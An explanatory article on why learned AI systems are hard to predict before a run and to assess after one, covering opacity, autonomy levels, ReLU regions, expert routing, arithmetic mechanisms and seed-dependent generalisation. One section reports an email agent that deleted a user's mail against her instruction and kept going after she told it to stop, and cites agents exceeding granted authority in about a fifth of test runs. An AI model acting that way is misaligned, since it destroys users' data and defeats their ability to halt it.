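# Predicting and assessing what machine-learning systems do when they run without human control

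## What does it mean to predict a learning system beforehand and to assess it afterwards?

In machine learning, people supply examples and a learning procedure, and the procedure determines from the examples how the software will respond. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots are all made this way. Before such a system runs, the people responsible for it want to predict what it will do, how it will do it, or how often it will fail. This is ex ante prediction. After a run, especially a harmful one, they want to establish what the system did, what caused that behaviour and whether it was a fault. This is ex post assessment. Both tasks are usually harder with learned software than with ordinary software, and they matter more when nobody is watching the system as it acts.

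### Rules and weights

Ordinary software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. For example, a car might follow this rule at a junction: if the red light is on, stop; otherwise, if the green light is on, go. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered a similar rule for people and asked what happens if a fault makes both lights appear together. The car's programmer may never have thought of that case, but anyone who reads the rule can tell before the car is driven that it will stop, because the test for red comes first. A reader can also see that the rule doesn't cover a junction where both lights are off. Large programs have millions of lines and nobody reads them all, but each branch is written in a form that a person can follow.

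The core of a trained system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (here the numbers that make up a camera image) into an output such as "stop", without separate lines of code for red and green. In symbols, y = f(x, w), where x is the input, y is the output and w is a long list of numbers called weights. The developer, meaning the person or organisation that trains the system, chooses the general form of f, and training sets the weights. The most common training procedure starts with random weights, feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the desired one, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with further examples, often many millions of times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed and the model only computes outputs from new inputs, a stage that engineers call inference.

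So f and w already determine, in a sense, the response to an image with both lights on (or the odds of each response, if the system includes a random element). But the model has no branch marked "both lights" that anyone could look up. The direct way to find the response is to obtain such an image and run it through the model.

Training alone does not make a system impossible to understand. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, exclude certain small trained models from their discussion because a person may be able to understand them. They distinguish two kinds of opacity in large models. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow any part of it but it has too many weights and connections to get through, or when the developer retrains it before anyone has finished examining it. It is opaque in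 principle when no human, including the developer, is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Not all AI is trained. Cummings (2026) notes that the vast majority of AI in weapons systems still follows hand-written rules, though efforts are under way to bring in neural networks, which learn patterns from data.

The input distribution is the range of inputs a system receives and how often it receives each kind. The distribution in training never exactly matches the one in daily use. For example, the training images may not include a junction with both lights on. Such a junction would then be an unforeseen input, meaning one unlike anything the developer trained on, tested or had in mind.

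### Degrees of human control

A model that labels images affects the world only when a person or machine acts on its labels. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose object detector wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard has to decide how to respond, the guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If the same detector is built into a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, perhaps out of radio range, the same mistake can kill someone. The model is equally unpredictable in both cases, but in the second nobody is in a position to catch the error.

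Much of the current concern is with agents, systems in which a model chooses actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results before it chooses again. Each result becomes part of the next input, so an agent's early actions affect the inputs it receives later. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action therefore has less autonomy than one that can use only a calculator but works all day unsupervised.

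On this view, "independently of human control" is a matter of degree, and Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels by what the user still has to do. Their running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The top two rows below follow the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same levels and sorts companies' in-house agents by risk.

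| Level | The agent's part | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Does the whole job | Can only monitor |
| 4 | Works alone except in specified risk scenarios | Gives or refuses the go-ahead in those scenarios |
| 3 | Plans and carries out the research, asking for preferences on the way | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes; may have no way to take over |
| 2 | Drafts a plan and does its share of the reading and analysis | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, can take over at any time |
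| 1 | Suggests search terms, summarises a report on request | Plans and directs everything |

Scales like this are much older than language models. The ARC paper traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance, and compares them with the levels of driving automation on which car regulation is now based. Two cruder terms are also widely used. A system with a human "in the loop" cannot continue until a person approves, whereas a system with a human "on the loop" continues by itself while a person watches and may step in. Wood and Rebera warn that neither arrangement guarantees control, since the person may not understand the system or may be too slow to step in, as any human would be in high-frequency trading.

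It is uncertain how much AI runs unwatched, and the available figures are indirect. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI model use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same share as for company card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most of this work. The weekly pattern is good evidence that they start it but weaker evidence that they supervise it, because an agent launched in the morning can run all day unwatched. Some programmers do let agents run this way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that new users of its coding agent approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users give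 the agent more freedom.

Companies may be growing more careful about the last step, putting changes into live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Because the drop was so steep for one month, it may be partly due to differences in who answered the survey.

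### What one may want to know before a run

Someone deciding whether to let a system run may want to know what it will output for a given input, what internal computation produces that output, or how often it fails over many inputs. Knowing one of these is not enough to know the other two.

The most straightforward thing to predict is a system's output, such as whether a car will stop at a particular junction with both lights on. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, measure a system's predictability by how far people can say what it will do. They include both correct and incorrect outcomes, since a system can work as its construction implies and still do something unwanted that nobody could foresee when it went into use. Anyone who has the input and a copy of the model can often predict the output by running the copy, but this doesn't help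 with inputs nobody has thought of yet.

A system's internal computation is the process that turns its input into its output. Suppose that two detectors both flag a soldier carrying a rifle, one by responding to the rifle and the other by responding to the camouflage jacket. Their outputs agree as long as rifles and jackets appear together, but differ for an unarmed hiker in a camouflage jacket. Someone who knew which computation each detector relied on could predict this difference before any hiker appeared, so it is useful to know the internal computation even when every output so far has been right.

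A failure rate is a different sort of knowledge, because it covers a whole population of inputs and need not identify a single bad one. Write p(x) for how often input x occurs in use, as a fraction of all inputs, and e(x) for the chance that the system fails on it. The failure rate is then

R = Σ p(x) · e(x),

summed over all the inputs that can occur. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If nine images in ten come from daytime, R is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 2.9%. Move the same detector to a site where half the images come from the night and R becomes 10.5%, though not one weight has changed. A failure rate therefore belongs to a model and an input distribution together, and a figure quoted without the distribution says little about use elsewhere.

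One can also be sure that failures will happen without knowing which ones. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study of military systems for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Both can be true because "inevitable" describes the rate of failure and "impossible to anticipate" describes the single case. An insurer likewise knows that some houses will burn but not which ones, though it has long records from a world that changes slowly.

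### What one may want to know after a run

Assessing a system afterwards again means finding out three things: what happened, what caused it, and whether it was a one-off or part of a pattern. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts a small email-agent incident that shows how differently the three can turn out.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. The setup gave Yue the right to approve each step, which is well short of full autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, but in practice she was an observer while the deletions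 continued.

What happened here is fairly clear in outline. The natural place to look for which messages were sent, in what order, and what text the model was given each time is the trace, the stored record of a run's inputs, intermediate text, actions and results.

The cause is less certain. The same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait appears to have been lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. Yet when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. If the instruction had been lost, this reply cannot be an accurate report of the agent's state during the deletions. Yue's question had also just reintroduced the instruction, so the agent might well have given the same answer whether it had lost the instruction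 or ignored it. Such a reply is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a tool, a person or the model produces afterwards, and it needs checking against other evidence.

A single run cannot show whether the agent's deletions were a one-off, however good the record. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs. This suggests that overstepping is common, but it does not give the chance that this agent, with this instruction and an inbox of this size, would start deleting again. Estimating that would require running the same setup many times on large inboxes and counting how often the agent starts deleting.

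The three questions mirror the earlier ones about output, computation and rate, but an investigator now has the actual input that led to trouble. That is a great advantage, though there may be only one case to study. Calling the event a fault also requires a standard for what the system should have done, and blame depends on what people knew. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) include in the assessment of a weapon after use whether those responsible reasonably anticipated its effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. If nobody could have anticipated the effects, there may be what the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) called a responsibility gap.

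### Where the distinctions come from

In 1950, Turing suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, one might program something like a child's and educate it, partly by reward and punishment. He said that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing already saw that someone could predict some of a machine's outputs without knowing much about the computation that produces them.

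The same essay has a less familiar example that complicates the contrast between learned and hand-written software. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The program involved no learning and used only 1,000 units of storage. Watching outputs from outside can thus be a poor guide to any program, even a simple one, though the author of a hand-written program can also read its code.

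Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues write in their review *The ethics of algorithms* (2016) that it is difficult to predict beforehand how a machine-learning system will handle a new input, and difficult to explain afterwards how it reached a particular decision. Both difficulties concern individual cases, so we can still know fairly well how often the system fails.

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR report (Holland Michel, 2020), distinguishes predictability from understandability. An AI system should do what people expect, and people should be able to understand why it does so. Either quality can occur without the other. A large model that sorts the same parts on the same factory line for years may be very predictable to staff who have no idea how it works. A ten-line rule in a drone is easy to understand, but its effects may be very hard to predict in a battle full of smoke, decoys and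 other drones.

Spazian and colleagues add that neither quality is static or universally measurable, since both depend on the environment and on how well the people concerned can understand the system. The claim that a system is predictable is therefore incomplete until one says for whom and over which inputs.

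## Why can't developers say which computations will handle a new input?

The developer of a trained model can read every weight, but the input determines which parts of the model affect the response. The developer therefore can't tell from the weights alone which computation a new input will set off. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this happens.

### Units that switch on and off

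A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a number called a bias to get a total, z. In a common design, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the unit then outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A unit with a positive z is called active.

An input's activation pattern is the set of units that are active for that input. Inactive units contribute nothing, and active units only multiply and add. The network therefore applies one linear formula to all inputs that share a pattern, and a different formula to inputs with a different pattern. Each formula multiplies every input number by a constant and adds the results.

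Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units, meaning units that sit between the input and the output:

h1 = max(0, x)

h2 = max(0, x − 3)

y = h1 − 4·h2

| Input | Active units | Formula in force |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | y = 0 |
| Between 0 and 3 | h1 | y = x |
| Above 3 | h1 and h2 | y = x − 4(x − 3) = 12 − 3x |

Suppose the developer wants the output to equal the input, and all the training examples lie between 0 and 3. The network gets all of them right. But at x = 5, h1 is 5 and h2 is 2, so the output is 5 − 8 = −3.

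Training on these examples could not have corrected this. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes when that weight changes. Three weights are involved in h2: the 1 that multiplies x, the bias of −3, and the −4 in the output formula. For every training input h2 is zero. Changing the −4 makes no difference, because it multiplies zero, and a small enough change to the other two leaves h2 at zero. All three gradients are therefore zero, and the weights keep the values they started with. If the random start had put +4 in place of −4, the network would have given the same answers up to 3 and then 13 at x = 5. (Some training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. That would move the −4 towards zero, but the examples would still have no influence on it.)

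*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system can be unpredictable even when it is "frozen", meaning that its weights no longer change, although people often blame unpredictability on systems that keep learning in use. Where the training data represent part of the input range poorly, the learned function's outputs there can be unrelated to the real pattern. More data helps, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables. With ten sample values per variable, two variables make 100 combinations and twenty make 10^20.

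In the two-unit network, a developer could have predicted the problem, because the second line shows that h2 switches on at 3 and a log of the training run would show that it was never active. Neither check helps much in a large network. Most units there may well have been active for some training example, and an unforeseen input can activate familiar units in a combination that no example produced. This could happen at the junction where the red and green lights are both on. Training would have shaped the units that respond to red and those that respond to green, but not what happens when both sets are active together.

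### How many formulas one network can contain

A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which the network applies a single linear formula. The two-unit network has three such regions. Each unit in a ReLU network is either active or inactive, so a network with N units can have at most 2^N regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues note this limit in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), then ask how close a network can get to it.

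Their answer relies on something like folding paper. A layer can map several separate stretches of input onto the same stretch of output, much as folding a strip lays its segments on top of one another. Any boundary that the next layer draws then appears in every segment, just as one cut through folded paper leaves many cuts in the sheet. Each further layer folds again, so the number of regions multiplies. For n₀ inputs and L layers of n units each, the largest possible number of regions is at least

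⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) · Σ C(n, j), summed over j from 0 to n₀,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. With two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this comes to 16^4 × 529, or about 35 million regions from only 96 units. The same 96 units in a single layer can make at most 4,657.

This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training ever finds them, and Montúfar and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of hitting on such weights at random may be very small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied typical networks in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They prove an upper bound on the average number of regions for networks with random weights, and argue that the total should be about N^n₀ / n₀!, however many layers the N units are divided into. For the network with two inputs and 96 units, this is 96²/2,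 or 4,608, several thousand times fewer than 35 million.

Hanin and Rolnick then tried to increase the number of regions through training. They trained the 96-unit network to memorise random labels for random points on a plane, a task where extra regions would help. The count started near 4,608 and rose only by a small factor. Their explanation is that a network gets very many regions only if its units switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. This requires z to cross the threshold repeatedly, which takes either very steep or finely coordinated slopes. Random starting weights seldom provide such slopes, and training seems to have difficulty producing them.

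This is a good answer to the worry that even a tiny network contains millions of unrelated formulas. For networks with two inputs, Hanin and Rolnick even listed all the regions by adding the units one at a time and checking which existing regions each new unit cuts in two.

The bound is less useful for the inputs people care about, because its exponent is the number of values in each input. Hanin and Rolnick's other experiments used images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. When a network has fewer units than input values, their bound returns to 2^N, which is about 8 × 10^28 for 96 units. For a network with 10,000 units and the same images, the bound is more than 10^1,000 regions. For images, they counted regions only along lines and flat slices through the space of possible images, and found about 96 on a typical line. Their theorem also doesn't cover networks that reuse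 the same weights in several places, as most image networks do, though they expect a similar result to hold.

The number of regions is only a rough guide to how unpredictable a network can be. Neighbouring formulas may be almost identical, and the output of a ReLU network never jumps at a boundary. In the two-unit network, for example, both formulas give 3 at x = 3, and the error grows only as x moves further away. Because folding repeats the same computation in many places, the formulas are also not independent, which Montúfar and colleagues suggest may help deep networks with unseen inputs. A developer can therefore have some confidence close to well-covered inputs, but not too much, because a formula can be steep. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that almost imperceptible changes in an input can produce abrupt changes in the output.

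### Routing between experts

Many of the largest language models have an explicit step that selects which computations to run. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many parallel blocks of units, called experts. To save computation, a small component called the router selects a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek's model card for V4 Pro lists 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for any one token.

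*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) writes the output of such a layer as

y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the experts i in TopK(s(h)).

The layer computes this in five steps.

1. It receives h, a list of numbers into which the earlier layers have turned the token and its context.
2. The router multiplies h by its own weights and so gets a score sᵢ for each expert.
3. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and drops the rest.
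4. It turns the scores of the selected experts into mixing shares gᵢ.
5. The selected experts each process h, and the layer adds up their outputs Eᵢ(h) in proportion to the shares.

The next layer of this kind has its own router, which selects experts again. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) adds that the router treats each token separately and that its selection may depend on the token's meaning, the subject of the text, and whether the token comes from text or an image. The same word can therefore go to different experts in a recipe and in a contract.

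Unlike a ReLU unit, a router can make the output jump when its scores change only slightly. Suppose experts A, B and C score 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, and k is 2. A and B run, and B supplies about 27% of the mixture. If someone changes a word earlier in the prompt and C's score rises to 1.02, A and C run instead, and B contributes nothing.

The number of possible selections is very large. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts to route between, according to *Tying the Loop* (2026). Choosing 8 of them allows about 4 × 10^14 combinations in each layer, if the design doesn't restrict which experts can run together. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Its release statement, published on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 as *Kimi K3开放日*, says the model selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, which allows about 7 × 10^33 combinations. In a model with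 50 such layers, a 1,000-token answer would involve 50,000 separate selections.

*GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes two further features of Kimi K3's design. Two shared experts run for every token regardless of the router, so part of the computation is always the same. The units inside the experts use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so they have no sharp switching point. However, a unit whose gate value is strongly negative outputs almost nothing, so the input still determines which units matter within each expert.

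As with linear regions, the raw count exaggerates the difficulty, because a trained router does not select at random and most of the possible combinations will never occur. But which experts it selects matters a great deal. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on a model that runs 8 experts at a time, measuring perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Keeping the router's selection but ignoring its mixing shares raised perplexity by about 50%. Picking experts randomly with the router's scores as the odds raised it by 310%, and picking them entirely at random raised it by 1,667%. The amount of computation was the same each time, so the damage came from running the wrong experts or mixing them wrongly.

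A developer can log which experts the router selects for any input they already have. For a new input, the router can't score the experts without h, and the straightforward way to get h is to run all the earlier layers on that input. Even a complete log shows only which experts ran, not what they computed.

### Rules of thumb in arithmetic

Different inputs activate different parts of a model, but this would matter little if the active parts always carried out the same general method. A pocket calculator switches different transistors for different sums, but people trust it with sums it has never computed because it adds them all the same way. Arithmetic is a good test of whether a language model has learned a general method, because one exists that children can learn, and there are far too many sums to memorise.

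Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of their detailed results concern Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. To find which components mattered, they ran the model on one sum, replaced a single component's output with its value on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two sums' answers changed. About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the units there, were enough for correct answers.

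The researchers then plotted when each of these units responds, and found that 91% of them follow some simple rule. One unit, for example, responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more probable. Other units respond to a range of values for one of the numbers, to a pattern in the digits, or to the remainder when the result is divided by some number. No single rule yields 158, but each makes it slightly more probable, and together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics", and place it between a general algorithm and memorised answers.

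Researchers switched off all the units that follow a given rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. This is good evidence that the rules produce the answers. The fall was only partial because other rules still favoured the correct answer.

Their analysis of mistakes compared a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The sums that the model got wrong had more matching units on average, but those units' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. So knowing which rules cover a new sum isn't enough to predict whether the model will get it right. A developer would also have to add up how strongly each unit responds to the sum, which more or less means running the model.

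Later researchers found more order than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. They found that the models represent a number as a position on each of several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a position along a line. To add two numbers, a model in effect moves around the circles. On the circle with period 10, for instance, moving 7 places on from 8 gives 5, the last digit of 15. This is a recognisable algorithm, but it did not make the models reliable. GPT-J, the model studied most closely, was right on only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100.

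In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of units for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. They gave a model the sum 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the ones group with its activity during 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer became 573, with only the last digit changed. The separation is incomplete, since the replacement in Llama 3 8B produced exactly the intended change in 51% of additions for the ones digit and 33% for the tens.

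Two papers from 2026 examine how widely a model reuses such machinery. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, and it uses the same 28 units to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Although this method is general, the model was right on only 82% of month questions with steps of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum (here, 30) but failed to convert it to the right month.

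*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared how three small Llama models handle sums written in symbols, as word problems and as computer code. Each model used the same small set of units in all three formats. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed it in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared units from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, so in those cases the model already had the right units, but the new wording had put them in the wrong state.

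The two accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that responds to results ending in 4 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but like part of a ten-mark dial when viewed with its neighbours. The more orderly account gives better grounds for prediction. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general addition circuit gives reason to expect correct answers on unseen sums insofar as the model keeps using that circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output. Either condition can fail on a new input. In the month questions, the addition often worked but a later step went wrong, and in the word problems, the shared units received the wrong activity.

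All of these experiments used fairly small models that had to answer in one step. A model that writes out its working or calls a calculator depends much less on these mechanisms and can be far more accurate. The findings are most useful as a warning against inferring a model's method from its correct answers. Before anyone examined the models' internals, a high score on three-digit sums was equally compatible with column arithmetic, turning dials and hundreds of overlapping rules, which may fail on different inputs.

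### How an agent's run branches

The process described so far has one input and one response. An agent repeats this process, and its environment supplies part of each new input. At each step, the model receives text c, which includes the user's instruction, and computes an action a = f(c, w), where w is the weights, as before. A tool carries out the action and returns a result r. The next input is c followed by a and r. The developer sets f and w, and the user writes the first instruction, but r comes from websites, files, other programs and other people.

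Suppose an operator asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one named "old_logs", and runs a command to check when anyone last opened it. If the command returns a date from three years ago, the agent deletes the folder. If the command times out, the agent might try another command, ask the operator, or assume that nobody needs the files. In each case, the error message becomes part of every later input in that run. It changes which units are active and which experts the routers select, and it may change a decision ten steps later.

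If each result left an agent just three significantly different next actions, a run of 20 steps could take 3^20 different paths, or about 3.5 billion. There are fewer outcomes than paths, because many paths end in the same place. For example, an agent that tries the wrong command first and the right one second still does the job. But an early difference can also persist. If the agent deletes a folder at step four, it can't recover the files later unless a backup exists.

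Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a related difficulty with recurrent models, a type of network that keeps an internal state from one input to the next. Because the output depends on the state as well as the input, the same input can produce different outputs at different times. An agent's accumulated text has a similar effect. The agent may respond to a "permission denied" message with a polite question at step two, but with a workaround at step fifteen, after a dozen other obstacles. Testing its response to the message in isolation would not reveal this.

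When Summer Yue's email agent ran on a real inbox, it took a branch that it had never taken in trials on a test inbox. The model and the instruction were the same, but the real inbox was large enough to make the software compress the mail, which led to the new branch.

Developers can replay an agent against simulated tools, but each replay samples only one path, and a second run from the same start may take a different one. They can more dependably rule out actions by removing tools. An agent without a delete command, or any other tool that could do the same thing, cannot delete files on any path, including paths nobody has thought of. Developers can therefore limit the harm without predicting what the agent will do.

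### What a developer can do with an input, and without one

A developer who has the input can run a copy of the model and record the output, which units were active, and which experts each router selected. They can also work out part of what the computation was doing with tools such as attribution graphs, which map the internal features that contributed to an output. For the two-unit network, a person can work through the whole computation by hand in a few seconds and find that an input of 5 gives an output of −3.

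Developers don't know which inputs a system will receive in the future, and they can't test every possible one. A small greyscale image of 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take about 10^1,888 forms. Almost all of them are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody has a list of the images that cameras will record.

Developers could avoid this with a shortcut that gave the answer for a whole set of inputs at once, with less work than running the model on each. Such shortcuts exist for small networks. The formula 12 − 3x covers every input above 3 in the two-unit example, and Hanin and Rolnick's procedure lists a few thousand formulas that together cover every input to a 96-unit network that takes two numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a method that answers such questions about behaviour for every computer program. It doesn't rule out methods that answer a particular question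 about a particular model, but no known method gives a complete and usable description of what a large language model will do with every possible request. To find out how the model will handle a request that nobody has written yet, the developer has to guess the request and run the model on the guess.

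## Why do systems that pass the same tests behave differently on unfamiliar inputs?

Developers can't try every future input, so they usually test a model on a sample. The standard sample is a held-out test set, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. A high score is good evidence about further inputs of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about other inputs, because models with different weights can get the same score. The two-unit network, for example, would pass the same tests with −4 or +4 as its last weight, but give very different answers for inputs above 3.

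### Many models fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns may depend on even the random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the random-number generator. The seed typically determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

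Suppose a detector has to flag soldiers, and its score is a·r + b·j, where r is 1 if the image shows a rifle and 0 if not, and j is the same for a camouflage jacket. Every training image shows either both, with a target score of 1, or neither, with a target score of 0. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit these images perfectly. Because r and j are always equal in training, each training step changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b keeps its random starting value.

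| Random start | After training | Score for an unarmed hiker in a camouflage jacket |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, b = −0.1 | a = 0.7, b = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a = −0.2, b = 0.4 | a = 0.2, b = 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the alarm goes off at scores above 0.5, only the second detector flags the hiker. A held-out test from the same source can't reveal this difference, however large the test is, because it contains no jackets without rifles.

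D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where relying on a bad clue improves a model's performance on the training data. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did help to predict the diagnosis in those data, so a second training run would probably produce a model with the same defect. With underspecification, a developer who has examined one model can't assume that the next run will produce one with the same weaknesses.

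### One hundred runs of the same model

The best-known demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, meaning that they trained each copy further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The task was to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

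On familiar kinds of sentences, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They mostly got the same sentences right and wrong, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model might assume that it does because both sentences contain the same words. On pairs that swap subject and object, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Results were reasonably consistent across seeds in five of the six main categories of sentence pairs. But a developer could not have identified which models took the shortcut from their ordinary test scores.

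These models seem to fall into two distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis in which Juneja and colleagues tested which of the 100 models could be connected by gradually changing the weights while the error stayed low. These connections divided the models into essentially the same groups as their scores on the shortcut sentences did.

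D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in several other fields. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, each with a different seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy of each set, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
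|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.5) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT is far more accurate than ResNet-50 on the altered images, but its copies still vary more on them than on ordinary photographs. The amount of variation also depends on the alteration. ResNet-50 copies vary over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as much on images with changed brightness.

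The researchers also fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two copies estimated the probability of disease about equally reliably on all four familiar camera types, but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth. Some variation of this kind is due to chance because tests on unusual inputs are often small. For instance, when the team compared ten skin-disease models across skin types, chance could easily explain most of the extra variation, though probably not for one of the types.

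### Does this still happen with newer models?

Training one of today's largest models a hundred times would be extremely expensive, so the recent evidence comes from smaller models and from fine-tuning. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with 2 billion weights six times on 460 hours of recorded speech. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the best and worst runs differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. On a different collection, Common Voice, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run that had scored best on the held-out recordings was the worst. With an 8-billion-weight model and three runs, each with a different random seed, the differences were 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice.

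All six runs began with identical weights, so the seed could affect the results only through the order of the examples and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained when the researchers turned dropout off, which suggests that the order of the examples mattered most. However, they had not fully controlled small differences in how the hardware adds numbers. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced but did not remove the seed's effect on the accuracy gaps between groups of speakers.

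For some skills, the random seed can determine whether a model succeeds or fails. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that did well and one of runs that did badly, so an average score would describe hardly any of the models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar split on many language tasks, with success more likely in larger models.

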